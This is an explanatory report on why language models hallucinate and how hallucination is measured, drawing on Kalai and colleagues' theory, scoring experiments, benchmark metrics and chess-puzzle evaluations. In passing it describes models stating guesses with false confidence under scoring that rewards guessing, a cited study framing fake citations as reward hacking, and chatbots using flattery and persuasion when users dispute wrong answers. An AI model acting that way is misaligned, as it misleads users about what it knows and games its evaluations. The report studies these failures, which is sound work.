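- $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid texts and of errors. The threshold is $1/|E|$.
- $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model produces texts above the threshold and how often those texts occur in real writing.

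The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Each error above the threshold adds $1/(2|E|)$ to the misclassification rate, because errors make up half the test and are all equally likely. It adds more than twice as much, over $1/|E|$, to the model's own error rate.

Below the threshold, the misclassified texts are the valid ones. Doubling their contribution to the misclassification rate gives the share of real writing that falls below the threshold, and the share of the model's output that falls there is within δ of this. Valid texts below the threshold make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of the model's total output, since there are only $|V|$ valid texts and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest of the output below the threshold consists of errors.

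The bound can be very close to the actual error rate, as it is for birthdays. Ignoring leap years, there are 365 possible statements about when someone was born, one true and 364 false. A model that has never seen the date gives each statement a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model counts as judging all 365 false. These judgments are right for the false half of the test and wrong for the true half, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 0.5. No text is above the threshold, so δ is zero, and the model must be wrong at least $1 - 1/364$ of the time, or 99.7%. A model that guesses a date at random is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

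A model can avoid errors by always replying "I don't know", but it will then be badly calibrated. Suppose 10% of real writing on the question says "I don't know" and 90% gives the true date. The model says "I don't know" 100% of the time instead of 10%, so δ is 0.9. The misclassification rate is 0.45, so the lower bound on the model's error rate is 2 × 0.45 − 0.9 = 0.

Pretraining discourages a model from always abstaining, because it penalises giving a low probability to text that actually occurs. Such a model would score very badly on every text containing the date. More generally, if a model's output falls above the threshold too often, scaling those probabilities down slightly would improve its training score. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the possible improvement per unit of scaling, so it should be near zero once training has settled. This agrees with the good calibration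 that OpenAI reported for pretrained GPT-4.

Even a well-calibrated model can state a guess as if it were a fact. If it spreads its probability over 365 dates, the software picks one, and the reader sees only that date. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Each answer looks like knowledge when read alone, and a reader can tell that the model was guessing only because the answers differ.

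### Birthdays, letter counts and chess

The inequality links errors in generated text to classification errors, and researchers understand the causes of classification errors much better. Kalai and colleagues focus on two of these causes, arbitrary facts and poor models.

Birthdays are arbitrary facts. No pattern connects a person's name to a date, so a model can learn the date only by seeing it. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data is a good estimate of how many more never appear at all, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With $N$ training examples and a share $s$ of facts seen once, the exact bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

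$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

With a billion examples and no miscalibration, the corrections lower the 20% only to about 19%. With 10,000 examples, they exceed the 20%, so the bound is useless. The model also rests on the idealised assumption that answers to different questions are unrelated, although Kalai and colleagues cite follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely support the relationship.

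A word's spelling determines how many times each letter appears in it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it always answered 2 or 3. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. If the two models had similar training data, missing information can't explain the difference. V3 is poorly suited to this task, partly because its tokenizer splits the word into pieces such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", and it has to answer without going through the letters.

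Some models can't represent a task at all. A trigram model, an old design, predicts each word from only the previous two. It therefore makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after "He lost it and was completely out of", although the first should end with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". If the two sentences are equally common, the model gets at least half of them wrong, however much text it is trained on.

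Solving a chess puzzle is much more like counting letters than recalling a birthday. The position and the rules determine whether a move is legal and whether it gives checkmate, so a model has all the information it needs. It fails when it loses track of the board or can't calculate far enough, and, as with DeepSeek-R1, writing out the steps often helps. Some chess facts are like birthdays, such as who won a particular game at a small tournament in 1954, but solving a puzzle doesn't require them. This comparison is an inference, because Kalai and colleagues didn't test chess.

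Their supplementary material has a version of the bound that suits a puzzle with one solution. If every question has exactly one right answer among at least $C$ choices and abstaining isn't allowed, Kalai and colleagues prove that some threshold gives

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right)\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$$

This version has no δ, so it also applies to a model after reinforcement learning, however badly calibrated. White has 17 legal moves in the original back-rank position. On puzzles with that many legal moves, a model that can't distinguish the solution from the other moves at all misclassifies 50% and must be wrong at least 94% of the time, the same as picking a legal move at random. If the best threshold misclassifies 10%, the model must fail at least 19% of the puzzles.

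Kalai and colleagues list other causes that may apply to chess. Some questions require more computation than a model can do, which could be true of a long combination. Some differ greatly from anything in the training data, like the boards that Hu and colleagues rotated by 180 degrees. Training data can also contain mistakes, and weak players have published plenty of analysis online.

### Why "I don't know" never wins

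Later training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models works against this.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. If a model gives an answer that has a probability $q$ of being right, its expected score is

$$q \times 1 + (1-q)\times 0 = q$$

Abstaining always scores 0. One of a finite number of possible answers is right, so at least one must have a $q$ above zero. Giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining, however small $q$ is. Even a random legal move in the back-rank puzzle has an expected score of 1/17.

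The proof assumes that some answer other than an abstention earns the point. "There is no mate" could earn the point in the altered back-rank position. But on a test where every puzzle has a solution, that reply always scores zero, as "I don't know" does.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades conversations on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so an invented answer can still score higher than "I don't know". Epoch AI's chess puzzles also use right-or-wrong scoring.

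A comparison of two OpenAI models shows how much such scoring can hide. Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last row of the table subtracts the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones:

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Right minus wrong | −4.8 | −56.2 |

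A leaderboard that counts only right answers ranks o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Its lead didn't come from greater knowledge, because when the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%.

### Making wrong answers cost something

Some exams discourage guessing by subtracting points for wrong answers, as the American SAT used to. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same in tests of language models and stating the penalty in the question. They call this an open rubric.

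Suppose developers want a model to answer only when its chance of being right is above a threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering is worthwhile if its expected score is above zero:

$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $q(1-t) > (1-q)t$, and the terms in $qt$ cancel, leaving $q > t$. So the penalty produces exactly the intended rule. These are the expected scores for two models that decide to answer:

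| Threshold | Penalty | Model that is 40% sure | Model that is 85% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.00 | −0.50 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the model that is 40% sure has an expected score of $0.4 - 0.6 \times 3 = -1.4$, so it should abstain. The model that is 85% sure should answer at every threshold except the highest.

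The preprint gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, which is a misprint for 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds. At 70% confidence, answering would gain 0.1 points on average under a penalty of 2 but lose 0.2 under a penalty of 3.

Giving a credit of $t$ for abstaining, with no penalty for errors, leads to the same decisions. Kalai and colleagues used this version in most of their prompts because it is simpler to explain. Either version helps only if the model can estimate its chance of being right, which models often overestimate on hard puzzles.

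### An experiment with four models

For the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues tested whether the scoring rule affects which methods look worth adopting. They ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without a method for reducing hallucinations. In this method, the model answers each question twice independently and then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

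Each cell shows the average score without the method, then with it:

| Model | Scoring not stated, no penalty | Scoring not stated, penalty 1 | Scoring stated, no penalty | Scoring stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
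| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column of scores shows ordinary accuracy. The method lowers accuracy for every model because some of the answers it withholds were right. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject a method that reduces false answers.

The second column shows that a penalty fixes this even if nobody tells the model about it. Telling the model about the penalty also lets it adjust. GPT-5 scored 0.05 when it didn't know that an error would lose it a point and 0.18 when it did, without any extra checking.

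The third column is less convincing support for open rubrics. With no penalty for wrong answers, the model has no reason to abstain, so the researchers replaced the agreement check with a prompt asking the model to pick the better of its two answers. The small gains in that column therefore come from a different method and can't be compared directly with the first column.

The models abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the agreement check, so each would have done better by replying "I don't know" to everything. A negative score means that more than one in four of the answers a model gave were wrong at a penalty of 3, and more than one in ten at a penalty of 9.

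These negative scores are also evidence against the simplest version of the incentive account. If models guessed only because wrong answers usually carry no penalty, stating a large penalty in the prompt should have stopped the guessing. Training may have reinforced guessing too strongly for one line in the prompt to undo, or the models may have been unable to identify which answers were doubtful. The experiment didn't train any models, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. It also used factual questions, so it is only indirect evidence about puzzles.

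### Objections and replies

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) also notes that Kalai and colleagues name both a lack of ability and a bad incentive as causes of hallucination but don't separate them with data. (Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.) The study compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but an honest response looks different in each case, so ability alone shouldn't explain a difference in behaviour. The paper describes its experiment as complementing the theory, not correcting it.

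Kalai and colleagues have been fairly open about these limits. In a December 2025 talk, Santosh Vempala, one of the four researchers, called their work "entirely theoretical" (the *Nature* experiment came later). In their summary for general readers, they accept that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". They argue that developers use benchmark scores to choose data, training methods and finished models, so a preference for guessing gets into the models indirectly.

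That is plausible, but developers choose their own training rewards and could penalise wrong answers even if every benchmark ignored them. The best direct evidence that rewards matter is still the experiment by Shi and colleagues, in which rewarding "I don't know" on some training problems got most of the small models to refuse again.

A practical objection is that people may not want a more cautious model. Science Norway's *Why does AI keep making things up that aren't true?* reports that the researcher Wei Xing used the preprint's data to estimate that a model following the proposal might answer "I don't know" about a third of the time. Xing thinks users would probably abandon such a system. If so, developers would have a commercial reason to reward guessing, however benchmarks scored it.

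Kalai and colleagues don't answer Xing by name, but open rubrics partly meet the objection, because a user who wants a best guess can ask for one. They admit that real users rarely state how sure a model should be before it answers. They also acknowledge that, besides answering or abstaining, a model can hedge, leave out doubtful details or ask a question. A chess student would probably be happy with a hedged answer such as "I think it's rook to e8, but I haven't checked every reply".

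Hallucinations can be avoided in principle, although some people argue that they are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a calculator and a fixed list of answers would never hallucinate if it answered "I don't know" to everything else, though such a program would be of little use. Their inequality implies only that a model can't both avoid errors and match the distribution of its training text when some facts are unlearnable.

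Kalai and colleagues reject the view that hallucinations will disappear as models become more accurate. They argue that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions have no available answer. This argument is weaker for chess puzzles and Sudokus, which contain all the information needed to solve them. A model that solved every puzzle would have no reason to abstain, and recent models make far fewer illegal moves because they have become better at chess. But until models can solve every puzzle, even stronger ones will have to recognise those they can't solve.

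### Rewards and the tone of an answer

Right-or-wrong scoring explains why a model gives a move when it is unsure, but not why it sounds sure. If a program checks only the move, "probably rook to e8" gets the same score as "rook to e8, which wins by force", so a model can hedge without losing points as long as it still gives a move.

Reinforcement learning on puzzles largely leaves tone unsupervised. A wrong move described as "100 percent certain" is penalized no more than one presented as a guess. Training can neglect what the reward doesn't cover, as it did with the written analysis in the chess experiments by Kim, Wang and colleagues, but they didn't measure how confident the text sounded.

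Training on people's preferences might explain why the tone ends up confident instead of doubtful, which a reward that ignores tone can't. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites research in which the people who compare answers for such training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones. A reward model, which learns to predict those preferences, picks up the same bias and passes it on to the language model. This is the only explanation considered here in which a reward directly favours sounding sure. People who aren't chess experts would probably favour confident answers, since they can judge how a comment reads more easily than whether a queen on e4 attacks b4.

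Using language models instead of people as judges might not help. The same paper cites evidence that such judges favour longer answers and often accept fluent errors. Hebbar and colleagues found the same weakness in an ordinary judge of chess comments. If developers used such a judge's scores as a reward, being correct would add little to a model's reward, while writing well could add a lot. No study cited here has trained a chess model this way and measured its tone, so the effect on chess explanations is a guess.

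### Habits of chess writing

Printed chess commentary is usually assertive. An annotator has had time to analyse the game, often with an engine, and writes that a move "loses a pawn" or "wins by force". Annotators tend not to comment on positions they couldn't understand. A model that learns from this commentary will pick up its tone and vocabulary, whether or not the model can do the analysis behind it.

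This explanation is reasonable but seems to have no direct evidence. Nobody appears to have measured how often chess commentators hedge, or compared otherwise identical models trained on cautious and assertive commentary. It also can't fully explain the confidence, because DeepSeek-V3 gave wrong answers about a birthday and the letters in a word just as flatly. More cautious books wouldn't remove the errors either, because the inequality of Kalai and colleagues still holds when the training data contains many honest statements of ignorance.

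The rules of chess may also contribute. A player can't pass, so even an unsure player has to choose a move before the clock runs out. Game records therefore show a definite move on every turn, with no sign of how doubtful the player was. Test harnesses that end the game after repeated invalid replies also require a move, so a model does better playing a random legal move than answering "I don't know".

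The rules of chess require players to move, which is strong evidence that models have to guess during games. This requirement explains much less about puzzles and explanations, where a model is free to express doubt. For example, DeepSeek evaluated most of the illegal positions in Hu and colleagues' test, although nothing forced it to. Even during games, the rules don't require a model to claim that its move is certain.

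### When earlier text shapes later text

A model writes one token at a time and normally can't delete what it has written. If an answer begins "Rook to d8 is checkmate because", the natural continuation is a reason, since books rarely follow such words with "actually, the rook can't move there". The model may therefore give a false reason for a move that it would have rejected if asked whether it was legal.

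Researchers use the term "snowballing" for an early mistake that leads to more mistakes. Kalai and colleagues list it among the causes proposed in earlier research, along with exposure bias, which arises because a model trains on text written by people but has to continue its own. They test neither. They argue that errors come from fitting the model to the distribution of language, and that writing one word at a time is statistically no more important than the fact that people also speak one word at a time. But their argument sets aside the limits of computation, and they accept that a model's design can add further errors. Snowballing could account for some of these, so the two explanations are compatible.

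Some evidence fits this explanation. In Parfenova's experiment, irrelevant explanations pulled Qwen2.5-32B away from correct chess moves, and *Multiple Choice Questions* found that written reasoning can strengthen a wrong choice. Neither result shows how often a model's own first sentence commits it to a wrong answer.

Reasoning models are less bound by what they have written, because they can try a move in the reasoning trace, reject it and start again before they answer. The experiments by Yoon and colleagues suggest that this prevents some false confidence. Backtracking doesn't help if the model misreads the board at the start and never rechecks the FEN line.

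A model can keep defending an answer after someone challenges it. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that the more people disputed answers they believed were wrong, the more the AI used persuasion techniques such as flattery. The article also describes the familiar opposite case, where a chatbot immediately agrees that it made a mistake and then makes another. In chess, a model could apologize for an impossible rook move, withdraw it, and then offer a second impossible move just as firmly.

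## How are hallucination rates measured?

Benchmarks divide the number of wrong answers by different totals, so two researchers can correctly report hallucination rates of 25% and 83% for the same answers. Benchmarks also differ in what they count as one error and how they treat missing answers. A published rate means little without these details.

### Five scores from the same answers

Suppose two models receive the same 1,000 puzzles. Model A gets 700 right and 250 wrong, and abstains on 50. Model B gets 650 right and 100 wrong, and abstains on 250.

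| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right ÷ all) | 70.0% | 65.0% | A |
| Wrong ÷ all | 25.0% | 10.0% | B |
| Wrong ÷ answered | 26.3% | 13.3% | B |
| Wrong ÷ not right | 83.3% | 28.6% | B |
| Right minus wrong, per 100 puzzles | 45.0 | 55.0 | B |

Model A is ahead only on accuracy, which treats a wrong answer and an abstention alike. Wrong ÷ all is the chance that someone who asks about one of these puzzles gets a false answer. Wrong ÷ answered is the chance that an answer the model gives is false. Wrong ÷ not right is how often the model gave a wrong answer on the puzzles it didn't solve. The last row shows penalty scoring, which takes off one point for each error.

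The three error rates rank Models A and B in the same order, but they can rank other models differently. Suppose Model C gets 900 right and 90 wrong, and abstains on 10. It gives the fewest wrong answers of the three models, but has the highest rate of wrong ÷ not right, at 90%. This rate can also rise when a model improves. If Model B learns to solve 100 of the puzzles it used to abstain on and makes no new mistakes, its rate rises from 28.6% (100 of 350) to 40% (100 of 250).

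One advantage of wrong ÷ not right is that easy puzzles don't affect it. If the researchers drop 300 puzzles that both A and B solved, wrong ÷ not right stays the same, but wrong ÷ all rises from 25% to 36% for A and from 10% to 14% for B, even though neither model has changed.

### GPT-5.5's 86% hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses this last denominator in its benchmark of factual recall. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer without tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another language model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the hallucination rate is

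$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partially correct}+\text{not attempted}}$$

A reply counts as not attempted only if it gives no answer. If 28.0 is wrong, "I think it's 28.0" counts as a hallucination, just as "28.0" does. The benchmark also has a net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model so far, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. The hallucination rate covers only the 43% of questions that GPT-5.5 didn't get right. It gave a wrong answer to 86% of those, or about 37% of all the questions. Subtracting 37 from 57 gives 20, which matches the model's net score at the time on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard.

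The same arithmetic, run backwards, gives the figures marked "about" for two competitors:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong ÷ all | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | about 37% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 55% | 50% | about 22% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 46% | 36% | about 20% | 26 |

A different model ranked first on each measure. GPT-5.5 answered the most questions correctly, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the fewest wrong answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest when a wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right answer adds. Gemini answered almost as many questions correctly as GPT-5.5 but gave far fewer wrong answers.

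Artificial Analysis has since replaced the question set. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, which means it answers about 12% of questions wrongly and has a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Claude Opus 4.7 had a much lower hallucination rate in April but answered a larger share of questions wrongly, on an easier set.

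The lowest rate on the new version is 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. It is too small to know many of the answers, so it presumably gets its low rate by abstaining. A model that abstained on every question would have a rate of zero. Its net score would also be zero, which would have ranked it fourth of the 36 models in the original test. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this, but no real model came close to abstaining on everything, and even the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions.

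The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 improved by 7 points on the benchmark over Opus 4.8, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. It attributes the higher rate to Opus 5 answering more often when it is uncertain. This explanation holds up. A higher rate alone wouldn't prove it, as Model B's example shows, but a 14-point jump is too large for the new knowledge to account for, and wrong answers must also have risen as a share of all questions.

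### Errors per move, per claim and per game

An illegal move on 0.5% of turns sounds rare, but as in the earlier estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro, it gives about an 18% chance of at least one in a 40-move game if errors are independent. The same calculation for other error rates and lengths gives:

| Error rate per move | At least one in 10 moves | In 40 moves | In 80 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 8% |
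| 0.5% | 5% | 18% | 33% |
| 1% | 10% | 33% | 55% |
| 5% | 40% | 87% | 98% |

A per-move rate of illegal moves can't be converted into a per-game rate without the game records, because illegal moves tend to cluster. They are more common late in a game, and a model that has lost track of one piece is likely to make another illegal move. Suppose a model makes 20 illegal moves in 100 games of 40 moves, a rate of 0.5% per move. Those errors affect 20% of the games if each is in a different game, but only 4% if four games contain five each.

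Retries also make the count of illegal moves ambiguous. If a model tries two illegal moves and then a legal one, a researcher could record two errors in three attempts, one faulty turn, or no errors.

The error rate for explanations also depends on the unit counted. Hebbar and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 without tools got 22% of its sub-claims about chess moves wrong, but about 46% of its whole claims. The figure for whole comments would be higher. A model could lower its error rate per comment just by writing shorter comments, so comparisons of that rate also need the number of claims.

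### Right once or right every time

Models often answer the same puzzle differently on different runs. Researchers measure this in two ways. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries is right, and pass^k is the chance that all k are. If a model has an independent 90% chance of being right on each try, pass@4 is 99.99% and pass^4 is 66%.

To estimate them, researchers run the model n times on a puzzle, count the c right answers, and consider every possible set of k runs:

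$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad \text{pass}^k=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Humanity's First Exam (Kelly et al.) uses six runs and scores them in sets of four. If a model is right on five of the six runs, every set of four contains at least one right answer, so pass@4 is 100%. Only 5 of the 15 possible sets contain only right answers, so pass^4 is 33%.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that a gap between single-try success and pass@k shows that a model can produce some solutions but not consistently. It adds that pass@k doesn't predict or set an upper limit on what the model could do after more training.

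Two models with the same single-try score can differ greatly in consistency. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), which uses auditing tasks instead of puzzles, ran each model eight times:

| Model | Right on one run | Right on all eight | Expected if runs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% | 5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% | 0.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% | under 0.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 18% | under 0.1% |

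Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash look equally good on one run, but Gemini got about a sixth of the tasks right every time, while Kimi got almost none right every time. The last column is far too low for most of the models because the failures are concentrated on certain tasks, as in Humanity's First Exam.

The reported rate also depends on the formula. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-5.2 succeeded on all 20 runs for 44 tasks, or 8.7%, but the published pass^20 is 11.75% because the paper uses a "plug-in" estimate, which raises each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. A task with 19 successes therefore contributes $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, instead of zero.

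### How much could be chance

GPT-5.6 Sol solved 64 of Epoch AI's 100 chess puzzles. A different 100 puzzles of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different score. With a share *p* right out of *n* puzzles, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.64\times 0.36}{100}}\approx 0.094$$

The score is 64%, give or take about 9 percentage points. Halving that margin takes four times as many puzzles, and 1,000 puzzles would reduce it to 3 points.

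The formula fails when a model makes no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. GPT-5 played 22 games without an illegal first attempt, but its true rate could be as high as 13% of games, since a model with that rate would play 22 games without one about 5% of the time.

When two models attempt the same puzzles, researchers learn more by comparing results on each puzzle than by comparing total scores. Suppose one model solves 64 of 100 puzzles and the other solves 58. If the first solved every puzzle the second did plus six more, a split that lopsided would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. If the first solved 21 that the second missed, and the second solved 15 that the first missed, the six-point lead could easily be due to chance.

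Running each of 100 puzzles ten times does not produce 1,000 independent answers. If the model always solves or always fails a puzzle, the extra runs add no information. Kelly and colleagues therefore calculated their margins of error by resampling whole groups of related questions, and Hebbar and colleagues resampled whole positions. Artificial Analysis runs its factual questions only once, because the net scores of a few models hardly varied over ten repeats. That is good evidence that rerunning the test changes the scores little, but it doesn't show how much a different set of questions would change them.

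### Which answers count as right

An exact-match test accepts one move, which is fair only if every other move is clearly worse. Accepting moves within a set tolerance avoids this problem but can be too lenient when one side is far ahead. Bhaskar and colleagues allowed the estimated chance of winning to drop by up to 10 points. Under that limit, a move that cuts a lead from ten pawns to six passes, because the chance of winning falls only from 98% to 90%, but a move that turns a level position into a deficit of 1.2 pawns fails.

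Both methods depend on the chess engine, Stockfish. Kolasani and colleagues note that their move-quality figures can change with its settings. Epoch AI could not establish which version had created its puzzles because it hadn't kept adequate records, and a newer engine might give different answers to a few of them.

Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. If 2% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model with a true error rate of 30% will appear to be wrong about 31% of the time, which hardly matters. But a model with a true error rate of 1% will appear to be wrong about 3% of the time, and most of its apparent errors will be mistakes in the key.

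Early drafts of a test often contain errors in the questions, answers or grading. Kelly and colleagues checked 251 groups of questions that people had found easy, and removed 115 because of ambiguity, wrong answers, grading problems or variants that changed the task. They also had Claude Fable 5.2 review the answers that their grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had marked wrong, and it flagged only 3% as possibly right. The review didn't cover answers marked right, so it couldn't show whether the grader was too lenient.

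### Telling memory from reasoning

A model may have seen a public puzzle and its solution during training. The simplest check is to compare its scores on public puzzles and on new ones of the same difficulty. Artificial Analysis did this for 86 models when it launched version 1.1 of its benchmark in October 2026, and net scores on the public and private questions differed by 0.2 points on average. Models had probably had no chance to train on the newly published questions by then, so the result mainly shows that the two sets are equally hard. If models later score higher on the public questions, memorisation will be the likely reason.

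Changing the rules is a stricter test. In the back-rank position, the prompt could state that rooks move diagonally in this game. Rook from e1 to e8 is then illegal, and a model that still plays it is probably repeating a familiar pattern. Researchers should first ask the model which squares the rook can reach (a5, b4, c3, d2, f2, g3 and h4), because a model that can't list them hasn't understood the new rule, which is a different failure. Unfamiliar rules make chess harder for people too, so a lower score on the altered game doesn't prove that a model had memorised the ordinary one.

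Milder changes, such as mirroring the board or renaming the people in a logic grid, keep the difficulty about the same. But the way researchers select the variants can bias the comparison between original and altered questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a variant only if at least one of seven models had failed it. This suits a test of consistency, but it would exaggerate any drop in accuracy on the altered questions.

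### Missing answers and second chances

Sometimes a model runs out of tokens, a filter blocks its reply or the connection fails. Researchers can count these cases as wrong, exclude them or retry them, and the choice can reverse a result. Hebbar and colleagues found that 74.2% of the claims in Gemini 3.1 Pro's chess comments were fully correct without tools, but only 52.0% were with tools, even though its share of false sub-claims had fallen. With tools, Gemini wrote no comment for 29.8% of the positions, and the researchers scored each of those as zero. Excluding those positions, the average is about 74%, the same as without tools.

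In one study, Kolasani and colleagues excluded games with timeouts when models played the random player, because they wanted to study the models' behaviour, but included them when models played the Dragon 1 engine, to reflect real use. When a model uses up its budget and has to answer immediately, Epoch AI marks the forced move in its data so researchers can separate it from the rest.

Some systems pass a question to another model when the first one refuses it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 fell back on Claude Opus 4.8 for roughly 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's overall index, and that the score included those answers. Vals AI, another testing company, published one score that included the substitute answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. The score with substitutes shows what a customer gets, while the other is closer to what the model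 does by itself.

Allowing retries can hide many illegal moves. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of being illegal, a model with four attempts per turn will fail to produce a legal move about once in 160,000 turns. In practice it will fail more often, because a model that has misread the board may repeat its mistake. The share of first attempts that are legal measures how well the model reads the position, while the share of turns that end in a legal move also depends on how the harness handles retries.

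### A procedure for a new puzzle

Suppose a researcher wants to test models on nonograms, grids in which numbers beside each row and column give the lengths of the filled runs. A sound test could go as follows:

1. Write the checker first, and try it on correct grids and on grids with a deliberate mistake. It should accept any grid that satisfies the clues, not just the one in the key.
2. Generate new puzzles in several sizes and use a solver to confirm that each has exactly one solution. Add some with no solution, for which "there is none" is the right answer.
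3. Before running any model, fix the prompt, the token budget, the number of retries and the treatment of missing answers. Tell the models whether they may abstain and what a wrong answer costs.
4. Use at least 400 puzzles, which keeps the margin on an overall score within about 5 points, and run each one several times. Give every model the same puzzles.
5. Publish the number of right, wrong, abstained and missing answers for each size, with first attempts counted separately from retries. Readers can then calculate whichever rate they need.
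6. Calculate margins by resampling puzzles, not individual answers, and report how often a model was right on every run.
7. Repeat part of the test with a changed rule, such as clues that count empty cells instead of filled ones, and check separately that the models understand the change.
8. Read a random sample of the replies by hand, including some that the checker marked right.

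## What makes answers more reliable?

A program that can detect a wrong answer can also block it. External checks like this work on any model without retraining, and they are very reliable for what they cover. But a chess rule checker covers only legality. Better moves or more accurate explanations require a stronger checker or a change to the model.

### Rejecting illegal moves

The simplest aid is a list of legal moves in the prompt. This prevents most illegal moves, but a model can still answer with a move that isn't on the list. A harness can check each move and prompt the model again if the move is illegal.

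In Lichess' *A Harness for LLM Chess*, a hobby programmer describes a harness that shows each model the current board on every turn, asks for reasoning and a move under separate headings, and rejects illegal moves. Each model also sees its own earlier reasoning, so it can stick to a plan. The programmer found that the games became more coherent, but the models still described them with "delusional confidence".

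Rejecting illegal moves improves move choice only a little. Suppose that in the back-rank position a model plays the illegal rook to d8 40% of the time, king to f2 40% and the mate 20% (invented numbers). If the harness rejects rook to d8 and each new attempt is independent, the model ends up playing the mate a third of the time, but it still plays the weaker king move twice as often. Rejecting illegal moves also leaves the model's explanation unchecked.

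Rule checkers for chess already exist, but for many other games someone would have to write one. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had a language model write them. They started from a Kaggle chess competition in which illegal moves accounted for 78% of the losses by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model.

The researchers have Flash write one function that proposes moves and another that checks whether a move is legal. They run the code in ten copies of the game and stop a copy when the code fails or makes an illegal move. Flash then receives up to five of the failures and revises the code. A search procedure keeps several versions and selects which to revise next, favouring those that make more legal moves.

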